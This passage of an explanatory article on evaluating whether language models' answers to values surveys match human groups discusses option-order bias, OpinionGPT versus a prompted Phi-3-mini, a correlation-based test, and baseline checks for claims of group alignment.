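They checked whether the gaps between countries reflected differences in their populations, such as a larger share of graduates in some countries. They reweighted the respondents so that each country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics. The gaps barely shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. But reweighting doesn't remove national differences in how people use a response scale, such as avoiding its ends, so it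 can't show that the remaining gaps are due to values.

The content of the questions probably explains some of the pattern. Several questions were about gender equality and gay rights, and Wightman and colleagues note that most models either supported equal rights or refused to answer. That would lower their scores with religious and conservative respondents for a reason unrelated to spread.

The researchers kept every scale in its original direction and did not vary the prompts, so they did not test the effect of option order. When they resampled the models' 20 answers, the overall scores changed noticeably but the gaps between groups stayed stable. This rules out chance variation between attempts as the main cause of the gaps, but resampling could not detect a preference for one end of the scale, because it would have been present in all 20 answers.

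### A shift of 0.20 from reversing the scale

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* shows how large such a preference can be compared with the differences between groups. The study used Phi-3-mini to imitate ten groups on 193 questions from the World Values Survey, and collected 500 answers per question for each group. One version of the model received a prompt describing the group. Another, OpinionGPT, had a separate component for each group, trained on posts from Reddit forums such as one where users ask conservatives questions.

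With the prompts, the average answer for liberals on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.48 in the original order and 0.26 in the reversed order, after conversion back to the original scale. For conservatives, it was 0.44 and 0.27. Reversing the scale therefore changed the averages by 0.22 and 0.17, while liberals averaged only 0.04 higher than conservatives in the original order and 0.01 lower in the reversed order. OpinionGPT's averages shifted by between 0.13 for conservatives and 0.30 for old people.

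A small difference in averages can hide larger differences on individual questions, so these figures don't show that the model treated liberals and conservatives alike. They illustrate why the study mixes both orders equally in its main results, because with only one order, an order effect could be mistaken for a difference between a model and a group.

The results also suggest that making a model's answers more varied can by itself bring them closer to people's. OpinionGPT's answers were more varied than the prompted model's and closer to people's, with an average distance of 0.198 against 0.219. The researchers then raised the prompted model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 0.6 to 1.0. This reduced its distance from 0.235 to 0.213, an improvement about as large as OpinionGPT's advantage, even though a higher temperature gives the model no new information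 about any group.

### A test that uniform answers can't pass

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* therefore also tests whether the models reproduce the correlations between answers to different questions. For example, if groups that value family more also tend to value respect for authority more, the answers to those two questions are positively correlated.

The researchers calculate each group's average answer to every question, which gives ten averages per question. They then correlate these averages for every pair of questions. After excluding 18 questions whose options have no order, this gives 15,225 correlations for people and the same number for each version of the model. They then correlate each model version's set with the human set. A result of 1 means the relative pattern of correlations is the same, and a result near 0 means the two patterns are unrelated.

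A uniform respondent has the same average answer for every group, so its answers have no correlations to compare. If the researchers sampled 500 answers from it for each group, chance differences would produce correlations unrelated to the human ones. An order bias that moved every group's average by the same amount wouldn't bring them closer to the human ones, because adding a constant to all ten numbers doesn't change a correlation.

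For scale, the researchers shuffled the human averages between groups, separately for each question, which destroyed the real relationships. They also randomly split the human respondents in half and compared the halves.

| Source of the answers | Match across individual questions | Match across 12 broad topics |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled human averages | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
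| Phi-3-mini with prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| One half of the respondents against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both versions of the model captured very little of the human pattern. OpinionGPT came closer to the groups' answers on individual questions but did worse on this test. This is consistent with part of its advantage on individual questions coming from more varied answers. The researchers suggest another explanation, that OpinionGPT's separately trained additions for each group may make its answers less comparable between groups.

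The test has its own limits. Each correlation depends on only ten groups, so one unusual group can have a large effect, and the groups overlap. The test doesn't measure how individuals combine their opinions, because the researchers average the answers within each group first. The model is small, and larger ones might do better. The test also requires a model to imitate several groups, so it can't be applied to a model's default answers.

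### Checks for a claim of group match

For default answers, researchers can first calculate a uniform respondent's score with each group separately. Suppose it scores 0.85 with renters and 0.80 with homeowners, while a model scores 0.87 and 0.86. The model's raw score is higher with renters, but it removes only 13% of the uniform respondent's error with renters, compared with 30% with homeowners. This is SimBench's calculation with a separate denominator for each group, averaged over many questions so that a single question on which a group is evenly split can't distort the result.

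For models that give one answer, a respondent who always chooses the midpoint is a better baseline than a uniform one. Another check is to reverse each group's answers, so that the share who chose "Strongly agree" becomes the share who chose "Strongly disagree", and recalculate the score. A uniform or midpoint respondent gets the same score both times. If a model does too, that score is not evidence that it shares the group's views.

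These checks should use answers averaged over different orders of the options, or at least over a scale and its reverse, with several runs in each order.

A model can pass all of these checks just by giving the answers that are most popular in the whole population. Researchers can test for this by treating the population's answers as another imaginary respondent. If a model particularly resembles homeowners, its answers should be closer to theirs than its match with the general population would predict. A model instructed to imitate homeowners should predict their answers better than the population average does.

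*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested models on the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. When the models stated a whole distribution of answers for the US survey, it was very close to the human one (Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.011 to 0.023). But when they predicted individual people's answers, they did no better than simple baselines, such as looking up how people with the same demographic characteristics had answered, and usually did worse.
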